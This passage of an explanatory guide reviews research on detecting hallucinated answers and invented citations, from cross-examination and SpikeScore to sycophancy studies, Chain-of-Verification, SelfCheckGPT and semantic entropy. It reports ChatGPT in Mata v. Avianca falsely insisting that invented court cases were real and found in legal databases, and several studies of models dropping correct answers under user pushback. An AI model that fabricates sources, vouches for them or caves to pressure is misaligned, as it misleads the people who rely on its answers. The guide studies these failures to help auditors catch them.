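| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 82.6 | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 79.1 | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 85.4 | 35.7% |

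These figures imply that the examiner also rejected about 3% of the true claims on LAMA and 15% of those on PopQA. On PopQA, where more than half the claims were false, rejecting every claim would have given an F1 of about 70.

It is less clear how much the follow-up questions helped. Cohen and colleagues report that leaving them out lowered GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, but the 78.0 comes from the version that votes over three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, so if the version without them was also a single examination, the voting accounts for nearly all of the difference. On PopQA the follow-up questions do seem to have helped, since a single examination scored 72.2 with them and 68.3 without.

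Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In 87.5% of ChatGPT's correct detections, the examiner had asked about something that must be true if the claim is true. In 70%, it had broken the claim into smaller questions. For instance, to test a claim about the second-oldest child in a novel, it asked for the children's birth order and ages. An auditor can ask the same kinds of question about a citation. If a model describes a cited paper as a trial in three hospitals, the auditor can ask which hospitals took part and how many patients each enrolled.

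When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer during the questioning in about 80% of cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned false facts that agree with one another, so the examiner would find no contradiction.

The method was also good at rejecting false answers that the model had produced on request. With majority voting, ChatGPT rejected 87.1% to 98.6% of them, depending on the benchmark. This is probably an easier test, because a model that gives a wrong answer on request may well be able to give the right one. The main results come from ChatGPT and GPT-3 models of 2022 and 2023, and the claims were short factual answers, so they don't show how well cross-examination detects references invented by a current model.

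### SpikeScore: measuring sudden changes in uncertainty

*LM vs LM* relies on the examiner to detect a contradiction. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead propose SpikeScore, which measures how abruptly a model's uncertainty changes as a conversation continues. They found sharper changes in conversations that started from a wrong answer.

After the model answers a question, a program continues the conversation with prompts from a library of 40. It starts with mild prompts such as "Great! Continue." and moves on to more demanding ones, such as a request to find fallacies and unstated assumptions. The program stops after the model's 20th answer. Deng and colleagues count each answer as a turn.

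A small classifier named SAPLMA gives each answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is a hallucination. It calculates the score from the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers that GPT-4o had labelled by comparing them with reference answers, so "hallucination" here means a wrong answer.

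If $S(k)$ is the score of answer $k$, the SpikeScore of the conversation is

$$\max_{2 \le k \le 19} |S(k+1) - 2S(k) + S(k-1)|$$

The expression inside the bars is the change from answer $k$ to the next one, minus the change that led to answer $k$. It is large when the score rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Take three successive scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3:

$$|0.3 - 2(0.8) + 0.2| = |-1.1| = 1.1$$

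For scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the result is much smaller:

$$|0.3 - 2(0.3) + 0.2| = |-0.1| = 0.1$$

A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 gives zero. SpikeScore therefore does not register gradual drift, which Deng and colleagues expect in both true and false conversations.

One of their sample conversations shows the kind of reversal that produces a spike. The model wrongly answers *The Book of Mormon* when asked for a 2003 satirical musical about the founder of Scientology. When the program prompts it to reflect, it gives the correct title, *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*. At the next prompt, it goes back to *The Book of Mormon*.

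To see whether the method transfers to new subjects, Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on one of six benchmarks and tested it on the other five, then repeated this for each benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC. For comparison, it includes SAPLMA applied only to the first answer, and ICR Probe, another detector that also reads internal activations. The last column shows SpikeScore with uncertainty scores based on the probabilities the model gives its own words.

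| Model | SpikeScore | SAPLMA, first answer only | ICR Probe | SpikeScore from word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.569 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.786 | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.747 | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.787 | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.711 |

Continuing the conversation made a weak classifier much more useful. But with an AUROC of 0.787, it still ranks a randomly chosen true answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen hallucination about one time in five.

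Deng and colleagues also calculate a lower bound for this kind of ranking from measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. Conversations that began with a hallucination had an average SpikeScore more than twice that of factual ones, and a standard deviation up to 2.5 times as large. The standard deviation for factual conversations was at most 0.2 times their average, $\mu$. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random factual one therefore has a mean of at least $\mu$ and a variance of at most $(2.5^2 + 1)(0.2\mu)^2 = 0.29\mu^2$. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, then gives

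$$P(\text{hallucinated score} > \text{factual score}) \ge \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + 0.29\mu^2} \approx 0.775$$

The bound applies only where these three measurements hold, so it guarantees nothing about a new subject or model.

Spikes might occur only because a model hasn't been trained to stay consistent, in which case the method would fail on models that have been. Deng and colleagues tested this with two pairs of models. The average AUROC was 0.741 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.746 for a version trained for consistent conversation. It was 0.747 for Qwen3 4B and 0.749 for a version tuned for coherence over many turns. AUROC did fall on some datasets, such as CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where it was 0.851 for Qwen3 4B and 0.821 for the tuned version.

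Instructing the models never to contradict the user or point out errors also made little difference. The largest drop among four models was from 0.758 to 0.743. Models often stopped following the instruction after four or five turns.

An auditor using an ordinary chat window cannot calculate SpikeScore, because the best version needs the model's internal activations and even the simplest needs word probabilities. Looking for an answer that changes and then changes back may still be useful when reading a transcript, but Deng and colleagues did not test this use. Their prompts are also unsuitable for an audit by hand, since many praise the previous answer or push for a revision.

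They also found that AUROC usually levelled off after 15 to 20 answers and sometimes fell slightly in longer conversations, which they attribute to true answers becoming unstable too.

### When earlier answers bind later ones

A model may also defend a false answer because it has already given it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In one set the question was whether a number is prime, in another whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and in the third whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" before doing any reasoning, and they were often wrong.

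The models then justified the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues asked about each false justification in a new session that did not include the earlier answer. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of those on the prime number questions. This supports starting an audit with open questions. The question "Which senators from New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania?" still assumes that some did, so it is better to ask where the state's senators studied. For a citation, questions about the authors and the journal should come before "Does this paper exist?"

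The experiment took place within single answers, and the models are old. More recent evidence suggests that models do not always stick to an earlier statement they can see. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested three smaller models on ten factual cases. In one condition, they replaced a model's true answer with a false one presented as the model's own. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the falsehood in only 0.1% of its later replies, and GPT-5.4 Mini never did.

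The cases came from established fields such as arithmetic, physics and geography, so the models could often recognise the planted error. Recognising an invented reference is much harder, so these results are not evidence that newer models readily abandon their own fabrications.

The same experiment shows how an auditor can introduce an error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the falsehood in 23.5% of replies when the user cited a peer-reviewed paper in support of it, and in 68.2% when the prompt presented it as verified information from a retrieval system. GPT-5.4 Mini again never accepted it.

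In 26.1% of the sessions in which the Gemini model accepted a falsehood under any condition, it never went back to the correct answer. An auditor who mentions a supposed paper or finding while asking a question may therefore affect every later answer. If that happens, discarding those answers is safer than trying to correct the model and continuing.

### When pressure makes a model abandon a true answer

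A model may also withdraw a correct answer just because the user expresses doubt. Researchers call the tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured its effect on ten models in the FlipFlop experiment. Each model chose an answer to a question from a fixed set, was challenged, and then confirmed or changed its answer.

Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

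| Challenge | Answers changed | Correct answers changed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | 21.4% | 7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | 24.8% | 8.1 points |
| The user has a linguistics PhD and disagrees | 47.0% | 43.9% | 17.9 points |
| The user's teacher said the answer is wrong | 54.4% | 52.2% | 22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | 54.4% | 22.9 points |

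Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so a reversal was some evidence of an error. GPT-4 was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer (30.3%) as a right one (10.4%). But 88.4% of its answers were right at first, so in 1,000 conversations it would abandon about 92 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Treating every reversal as proof of an error would therefore be a mistake about 72% of the time.

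The FlipFlop models are now out of date, but some newer ones behave similarly. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) of TELUS Digital, a company that sells AI services, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" The follow-up halved GPT-5.2's correct answers, from 133 to 67, but barely changed the totals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (131 to 132) and Gemini 3 Pro (169 to 174).

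A model's accuracy does not show how it will respond to a challenge. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models arguments against their answers and found that even models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how often they abandoned correct ones. Models changed their answers more often when the experimenters presented the opposing argument as the model's own. An auditor should therefore avoid saying "But you said earlier that...", at least until the neutral questions are finished.

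The kind of pressure also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model its own verdict on a short moral story, added a line of pushback and asked for the verdict again. The user either stated the opposite opinion or only questioned the verdict. They then measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after pushback than when asked again without any.

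The models that changed their answers in response to an opposing opinion were mostly not the ones that did so in response to a bare challenge. A fairly confident opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answers by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the challenge. Neither affected Claude Opus 5's rate.

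The effects were about 40 points larger when a model's own verdicts on a story were almost evenly divided than when they were always the same. This fits the idea that models reverse themselves most when they are unsure. But moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, so the percentages do not measure lost accuracy.

Huang and Zhang also ran arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a changed answer was an improvement. One model reworked the problem and corrected its answer, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. In an audit, the reasoning given for a reversal therefore deserves as much attention as the reversal itself. An auditor can test an explanation such as "I miscounted the rows" when it comes with a new count, but has nothing to check in a bare apology.

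Pressure also made the models more likely to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, regardless of which verdict "no" stood for. Open questions avoid this bias, which may contribute to a "no" when an auditor expresses doubt and then asks "Does this paper exist?"

Small models can be especially unreliable under pressure. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models replaced right answers with wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but replaced wrong answers with right ones in 12.5% and 14.0%. According to a follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), this gap shrinks in larger models and disappears at around 7 to 8 billion weights.

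A model that changes right and wrong answers at the same rate can still lose more right answers than it gains. If it starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and changes 20% of each, it loses 16 right answers and gains only 4.

The follow-up also recommends counting switches to a wrong answer separately from withdrawals that leave no answer. For one small Qwen model, emotional pushback produced fewer switches than simple pushback. When the count also included withdrawals, emotional pushback appeared to have the larger effect, though that difference could have been due to chance. In a claim table, the auditor should likewise record whether a model replaced the author's name or only said it was unsure of the name.

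An auditor who challenges the model should do so last, after asking the neutral questions and repeating the first one. The auditor should use the same wording for every source, and it helps to include some sources that the auditor knows are real. If the model reverses itself on those as readily as on the suspect ones, its reversals are not evidence of fabrication.

### Two conversations from 2023

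Two well-known conversations with ChatGPT show how differently a model can respond to questions about an invented source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a document citing court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion of June 2023 describes how ChatGPT responded when one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, questioned it about them.

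Schwartz asked whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real too. Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

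*Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023) describes the other conversation, in which Davis asked ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that had supposedly found 9% more citations for tweeted articles. Davis had worked on the subject for years and did not know the study. He searched for it for about 20 minutes and asked an editor at the association's journal, *Science*, who had not heard of it either.

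Davis then asked ChatGPT for the source of the study. It apologised for its mistake and said it could not find any such study by the association. When asked how this had happened, it attributed the mistake to training data that ended in 2021. Davis points out that this does not explain how it came to invent a study. A model's explanation of an error needs checking like any other claim it makes.

Both men asked ChatGPT for its source, but Davis began with this open question, while Schwartz asked it after ChatGPT had said that the case was real. The different responses they received fit the advice to leave yes-or-no questions until later, but two conversations are too few to show that the order of the questions caused the difference. Readers who commented on Davis's article reported both kinds of response. One said that when asked for the page number of a quotation, ChatGPT admitted inventing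 the quotation. Another said that ChatGPT cited several papers that did not exist, then insisted that it never made up papers.

Davis's search and his message to the editor were better evidence than ChatGPT's apology, since models also apologise for correct answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, Llama 2 7B apologised in 92.7% of conversations, although about half its first answers were correct.

In the *Mata* case, the invented decision contained a contradiction. Castel notes in his opinion that the decision begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to the claims of Anish Varghese, a passenger whom the airline had not allowed to board a flight. Comparing these passages would have exposed the problem without another question to ChatGPT.

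## Putting the same question in separate sessions

Schwartz and Davis both questioned ChatGPT in a conversation that already contained the invented source. In a fresh session, the model has only the new question and its weights, so it has to recall or guess the authors again.

### Checking with and without the first answer in view

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured how much it helps to hide a model's earlier answer from it when it checks its own work. In their method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

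"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" compares three ways for a model to answer questions that check its own draft. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. In the two-step version, the prompt for the answers contains all the questions but not the draft. In the factored version, each prompt contains only one question, as it would in a fresh session. The model, Llama 65B, had to list people of a given profession born in a given city, list members of a Wikipedia category, and write biographies.

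| Version | City lists: share correct | Category lists: share correct | Biographies: facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9% |
| Joint (draft in view) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8% |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored (draft hidden, one question at a time) | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7% |

In every comparison, hiding the draft gave better results than showing it. Separating the questions from each other made less difference. The checks also removed some correct items. On the city lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

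The wording of the questions mattered only when the draft was hidden. On the category lists, the factored version scored 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions, while the joint version scored 0.15 with both. The test had only 55 lists, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.19 may be partly due to chance.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that only about 17% of the names in the original city lists were right, although the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. It could often recall the right fact but failed to use it when writing the list. A fresh session can bring out Hillary Clinton's birthplace because the model can recall it, but an invented paper has no authors to recall. For an invented paper, a fresh session can only show that the model's guesses vary or that it declines to guess.

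*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later system that answers the test questions from retrieved documents and searches for more documents when its confidence is low. The system is therefore a check against outside evidence.

### How to run the check

The auditor opens a new conversation for every question, with memory and web search switched off. If search is on, a matching answer may only show that the model found the same page twice. The auditor can instead use a program that sends each question to the model without earlier messages. The model version should stay the same throughout.

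The question should contain the full title but leave out the authors, year and journal that the model gave earlier. Agrawal and colleagues asked the model who wrote a given title and told it to list only the names. That wording leaves little room for an answer such as "I don't know", so an auditor may prefer to add "or say if you do not know".

As Agrawal and colleagues point out, versions of the same paper can differ in year and place of publication, so it is better to ask who the authors are.

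The temperature should be well above zero so that the answers can vary. Most of the experiments described below used a temperature of 1. Chat windows seldom show this setting, so an auditor has to use the programming interface to control it.

How often an invented paper passes by luck depends on how many times the question is repeated. Suppose a source passes if more than half of the answers name the same authors. The table shows how often three invented papers would pass. It leaves out the rare cases where more than half of the answers agree on one of the less likely author lists in the second and fourth columns.

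| Answers collected | Real paper; model gives the right authors 90% of the time | Invented paper; ten equally likely author lists | Invented paper; model gives one list 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 28% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 97% |

Comparing five answers instead of three removes most of the chance matches. But if an invented title strongly suggests one set of authors, as in the last column, more repetitions make the title even more likely to pass.

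Finally, the auditor needs a score for how well the answers agree. With three answers there are three pairs. If $o_{12}$ is the overlap between the first and second author lists, from 0 for no shared names to 1 for identical lists, the score is

$$s = \frac{o_{12} + o_{13} + o_{23}}{3}$$

If two lists are identical and the third has no names in common with them, the score is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33. Agrawal and colleagues first calculated the overlaps by comparing strings of letters, but middle initials, accents and other variations made this inaccurate, so they had the language model estimate each overlap instead. A person checking a handful of sources can estimate the overlaps by eye.

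A reply that listed no authors scored an overlap of 0. A reply such as "I could not find a reference with that title" therefore counted as evidence of fabrication, which is reasonable if the model rarely says this about real papers. A more cautious model may also say it about obscure real ones. It is safer to count these replies separately and to check how often the model gives them when asked about real papers of similar age and prominence.

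### The 2023 test on computer-science titles

Agrawal and colleagues tried this procedure on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact title returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's judgments matched the Bing results on at least 99.

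By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. The Llama 2 models invented between 66.2% and 76.7%.

Each model then answered questions about its own titles. For the direct question, the researchers collected ten answers at temperature 1 and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. They tried three wordings. In the first, they just asked whether the reference existed. In the second, they added that a language model had generated it, and in the third, they also showed other references for comparison. For the indirect question, they collected three author lists and averaged the overlap between them.

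On GPT-4's titles, the plain wording was the best of the direct questions, with an AUROC of 0.887. The indirect question scored 0.878, meaning it ranked a random invented title as more suspect than a random real one about 88% of the time. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question did better than any direct question. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model. None of the methods worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model.

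The direct question does well, even though two "yes" answers are weak evidence that a paper exists, because its score is the share of "yes" answers and doesn't depend on whether the answers agree. The score separates real titles from invented ones well if GPT-4 answers "yes" nine times out of ten for real titles and three times out of ten for invented ones, but it is useless if GPT-4 answers "yes" to everything.

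Both methods missed invented titles that sounded plausible. When asked three times who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, a book it had invented, GPT-4 always named Frederick S. Hillier and Gerald J. Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented book therefore got a perfect agreement score. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, GPT-4 named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of its three answers.

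A model can give the same wrong answer about a source in every session, and repeating the question won't expose these self-consistent errors. They may be fairly common for references, because many of the invented titles were mixtures of real ones. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing* may combine a real title about grid computing with another about access control in the cloud. When asked who wrote a paper with such a title, the model can name the people who wrote one of the real papers.

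In the opposite error, a model guesses at who wrote a real paper. Agrawal and colleagues consider this less serious because, in many uses, finding invented references matters more than keeping every real one.

They concede that consulting publication indexes would be more accurate for someone who only wants to detect false references, and they call their own methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". Questioning GPT-4 about its 1,000 titles cost roughly $74, whereas 3,000 Bing searches, enough for the titles from all three OpenAI models, cost $75. Looking up a title therefore cost about a third as much, and the searches also supplied the labels they used to measure the questioning's accuracy.

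The experiment used 2023 models and prices, and all the titles came from computer science, which is unusually well represented online. Repeated questioning revealed a lot about whether a title was real, but the results don't give auditors an error rate they can apply to a current model.

### Repeating the request for references

An auditor can also repeat the request that produced the references and see which ones appear again. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompts asked for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and artificial intelligence. Each model received each of these prompts three times and had no access to search.

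A program looked up the models' 69,557 citations in three bibliographic databases and found no match that met the main standard for 41.7% of them. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models did not always do better, since Haiku 4.5's predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had a lower rate of 48.8%.

Database records matched 28.6% of the citations that a model gave in only one of the three repetitions, and 88.9% of those it gave in two or three. A researcher could therefore ask the same model three times and keep only the references that recur.

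A reference's failure to recur in a second session is weaker evidence of fabrication than a change in its listed authors. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers. On a subject with hundreds of real papers, a model can name eight in one session and eight others in the next without contradicting itself. For an auditor checking one suspect reference, asking about that title makes more sense than repeating the whole request.

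The experiment also included prompts in which the model chose papers from a list Naser supplied. These citations seem to be part of the total, because the overall rate of 41.7% is lower than the rate for either kind of open request (74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for foundational ones). If the repetition figures also include these citations, they make repetition look more useful than it is, since a model can easily repeat a title that appears in the prompt each time.

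### How the match threshold changes the result

The larger problem with these percentages is how Naser decided that a citation was hallucinated. The program gave each citation a score from 0 to 100 for its best database match. Title similarity counted for 60 points, author overlap for 20 and the year for 20. A citation scoring 80 or more counted as real, and in the main results everything below 80 counted as hallucinated.

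A small error can put a real paper below that threshold. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the real title has ten distinct words and the model leaves out a four-word subtitle. The similarity is 6/10, which earns 36 of the 60 points. Even with every author and the year correct, the citation scores 76 and counts as hallucinated.

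Of the citations counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for a sample of 75 citations from that band, and it classified 71 as real. It also classified 8 citations as real in a sample of 75 from the hallucinated group. GPT-4.1 mini may have made mistakes, but these results strongly suggest that more than half of the "hallucinated" citations were real papers with errors in the details.

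With the line at 65, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 56.8% to 22.8%, while GPT-5 mini, which made fewer near misses, drops only from 11.4% to 9.3%. The models' ranking also changes: GPT-5 nano moves from second to fifth, and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

The threshold affects the repetition figures too. Suppose about 55% of the unmatched citations in each group were real (58.3% × 71/75). Then about 68% of the citations given once would be real papers, compared with 95% of those given more than once. Repetition would still be a good sign, but discarding every citation that appeared once would remove about two real papers for each invented one.

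The true proportions may differ between the groups, perhaps partly because of spelling. If a model words a real title slightly differently each time, a program may count each version as a separate citation that appeared once. These differences also lower the match score. Citations that fail to recur would then look invented, even when some refer to the same real paper with its title garbled in different ways.

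An auditor also needs to remove invented papers but correct real ones with garbled titles, and can't reliably distinguish the two by checking whether sessions agree.

Naser left out the largest models and those that specialise in reasoning, so the figures come from small and mid-sized ones. The study is more useful for the pattern Naser found than for predicting how often a current flagship model will invent a reference.

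### Measuring agreement in longer answers

Author lists are easy to compare, but most provenance claims are written as sentences. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a general method for these. The method takes a model's answer, generates 20 more answers to the same prompt in separate runs at temperature 1, and compares every sentence of the original with each new answer.

They tried several ways of making the comparison. In the one that is simplest to follow, they ask a language model whether each new answer supports the sentence. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the 20 answers, so 5 "yes" results and 15 "no" results give a score of 0.75.

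For their test, GPT-3 wrote 238 short passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators found that 27% of the 1,908 sentences were accurate. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, later tested SelfCheckGPT on the same passages with two small open models. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 with Qwen2.5 7B. Random guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences that were hallucinated.

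A sentence can lack support just because the other answers don't cover its subject. If the original reply mentions a survey's funder and the 20 new replies don't, the score is high even though nothing contradicts the claim. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by asking the model a specific question and grouping the answers by meaning. They group two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

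They then calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In the simpler version of the method, which works with any chatbot, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If ten answers about a paper's authors all name the same people, the entropy is 0. If seven name one team, two name another and one names a third, it is 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Like the sum of squares used earlier for author lists, entropy measures how concentrated the answers are.

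Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691, because it treated every rephrasing as a different answer. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687.

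The grouping can go wrong when one answer is more precise than another. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't imply the day, so the program put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer. An auditor should not count the added detail as a conflict.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, collected three new answers to every question, and grouped these with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. An auditor can do the same with the rows of a claim table. For the row "the wave covered 4,812 adults", the auditor can ask "How many adults did the 2021 wave of the Northern Work Survey cover?" in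 several fresh sessions.

The researchers designed semantic entropy to find arbitrary errors, meaning wrong answers that change from one run to the next. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### One answer per fact

These methods need many answers for each claim. Gupta and colleagues designed ConFactCheck to use fewer. A program picks out names, dates and numbers in the answer, and a small model writes one question about each. The model under test answers each question once at low temperature, and GPT-4.1 mini judges whether the new answer agrees with the original.

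In their example, the original answer lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked separately for the years, the model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022. The program can therefore identify the years as the error, whereas a method that scores sentences would flag the whole sentence.

A single answer at low temperature does not show whether other answers were almost as likely. ConFactCheck therefore checks the probabilities of the five most likely words at each point in the new answer. If they are close to equal, it marks the fact as hallucinated even though the two answers match.

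The table compares the method with the version of SelfCheckGPT described above, again using the area under the precision-recall curve. The first three rows are sets of factual questions, and the last is the set of GPT-3 passages.

| Test set | ConFactCheck, Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 8B | ConFactCheck, Qwen2.5 7B | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
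| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3 passages | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

SelfCheckGPT did better in four of the eight comparisons and ConFactCheck in three, with one tie. ConFactCheck is more efficient. On Natural Questions, it made an average of 3.8 model calls, against 20 for SelfCheckGPT, and with Llama it took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4.

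An auditor who sees only text can't use the probability test. Removing it lowered ConFactCheck's score on WebQA from 0.66 to 0.56 with Llama, but only from 0.71 to 0.68 with Qwen. The auditor can instead sample several answers at a higher temperature, which reveals the same uncertainty in the text.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the program sometimes wrote questions that are ambiguous without the original text, such as "Who was the building named after?"

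### Asking other models

A different model has different weights and may not share the first model's mistakes. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. The match threshold and the supplied lists affect these percentages in the same way as they affect the repetition figures, so the real gap between titles cited by one model and those cited by several is probably smaller.

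Models from the same developer are less independent of each other. For each pair of models, Naser divided the number of titles both had cited by the number either had cited. The result was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. If three models agree on a reference and two of them come from one family, their agreement is weaker evidence that the reference is real than if all three came from different families.

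Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, built a method like SelfCheckGPT that draws its extra answers from several models and rewords the prompt. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. They tested it on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which people had marked the factual errors.

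The method identified answers containing an error with an F1 score of 65.1, against 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT. When all the extra answers came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method's score fell to 62.0, the same as SelfCheckGPT's. For single sentences, using several models made almost no difference (49.2 against 48.5).

The choice of judge mattered much more. Using Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised the F1 score for whole answers from 65.1 to 76.3. Having the judge assess whole answers instead of sentences lowered the score to 46.5. Collecting more answers did not steadily raise the score, which was 64.6 with three answers, 66.7 with five, 65.1 with ten and 64.5 with twenty. An auditor with limited time would therefore do better to compare five answers carefully than to collect twenty.

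This checking takes a lot of computation. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, checking an answer against ten others took about 36 times as much computation as producing it. Using three answers and having the judge assess all the sentences together reduced this to about 8 times.

Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may amplify their shared biases. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two models may both attribute an invented operations research textbook to Hillier and Lieberman. If the first model's answer includes a well-known author in the field, the auditor should expect the same name from other models and give their agreement little weight.

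## Fabricated sources that the model describes consistently

GPT-4 invented an operations research textbook and credited it to the same two real authors each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies how common such self-consistent errors are and how well different detectors find them.

### How a false answer becomes stable

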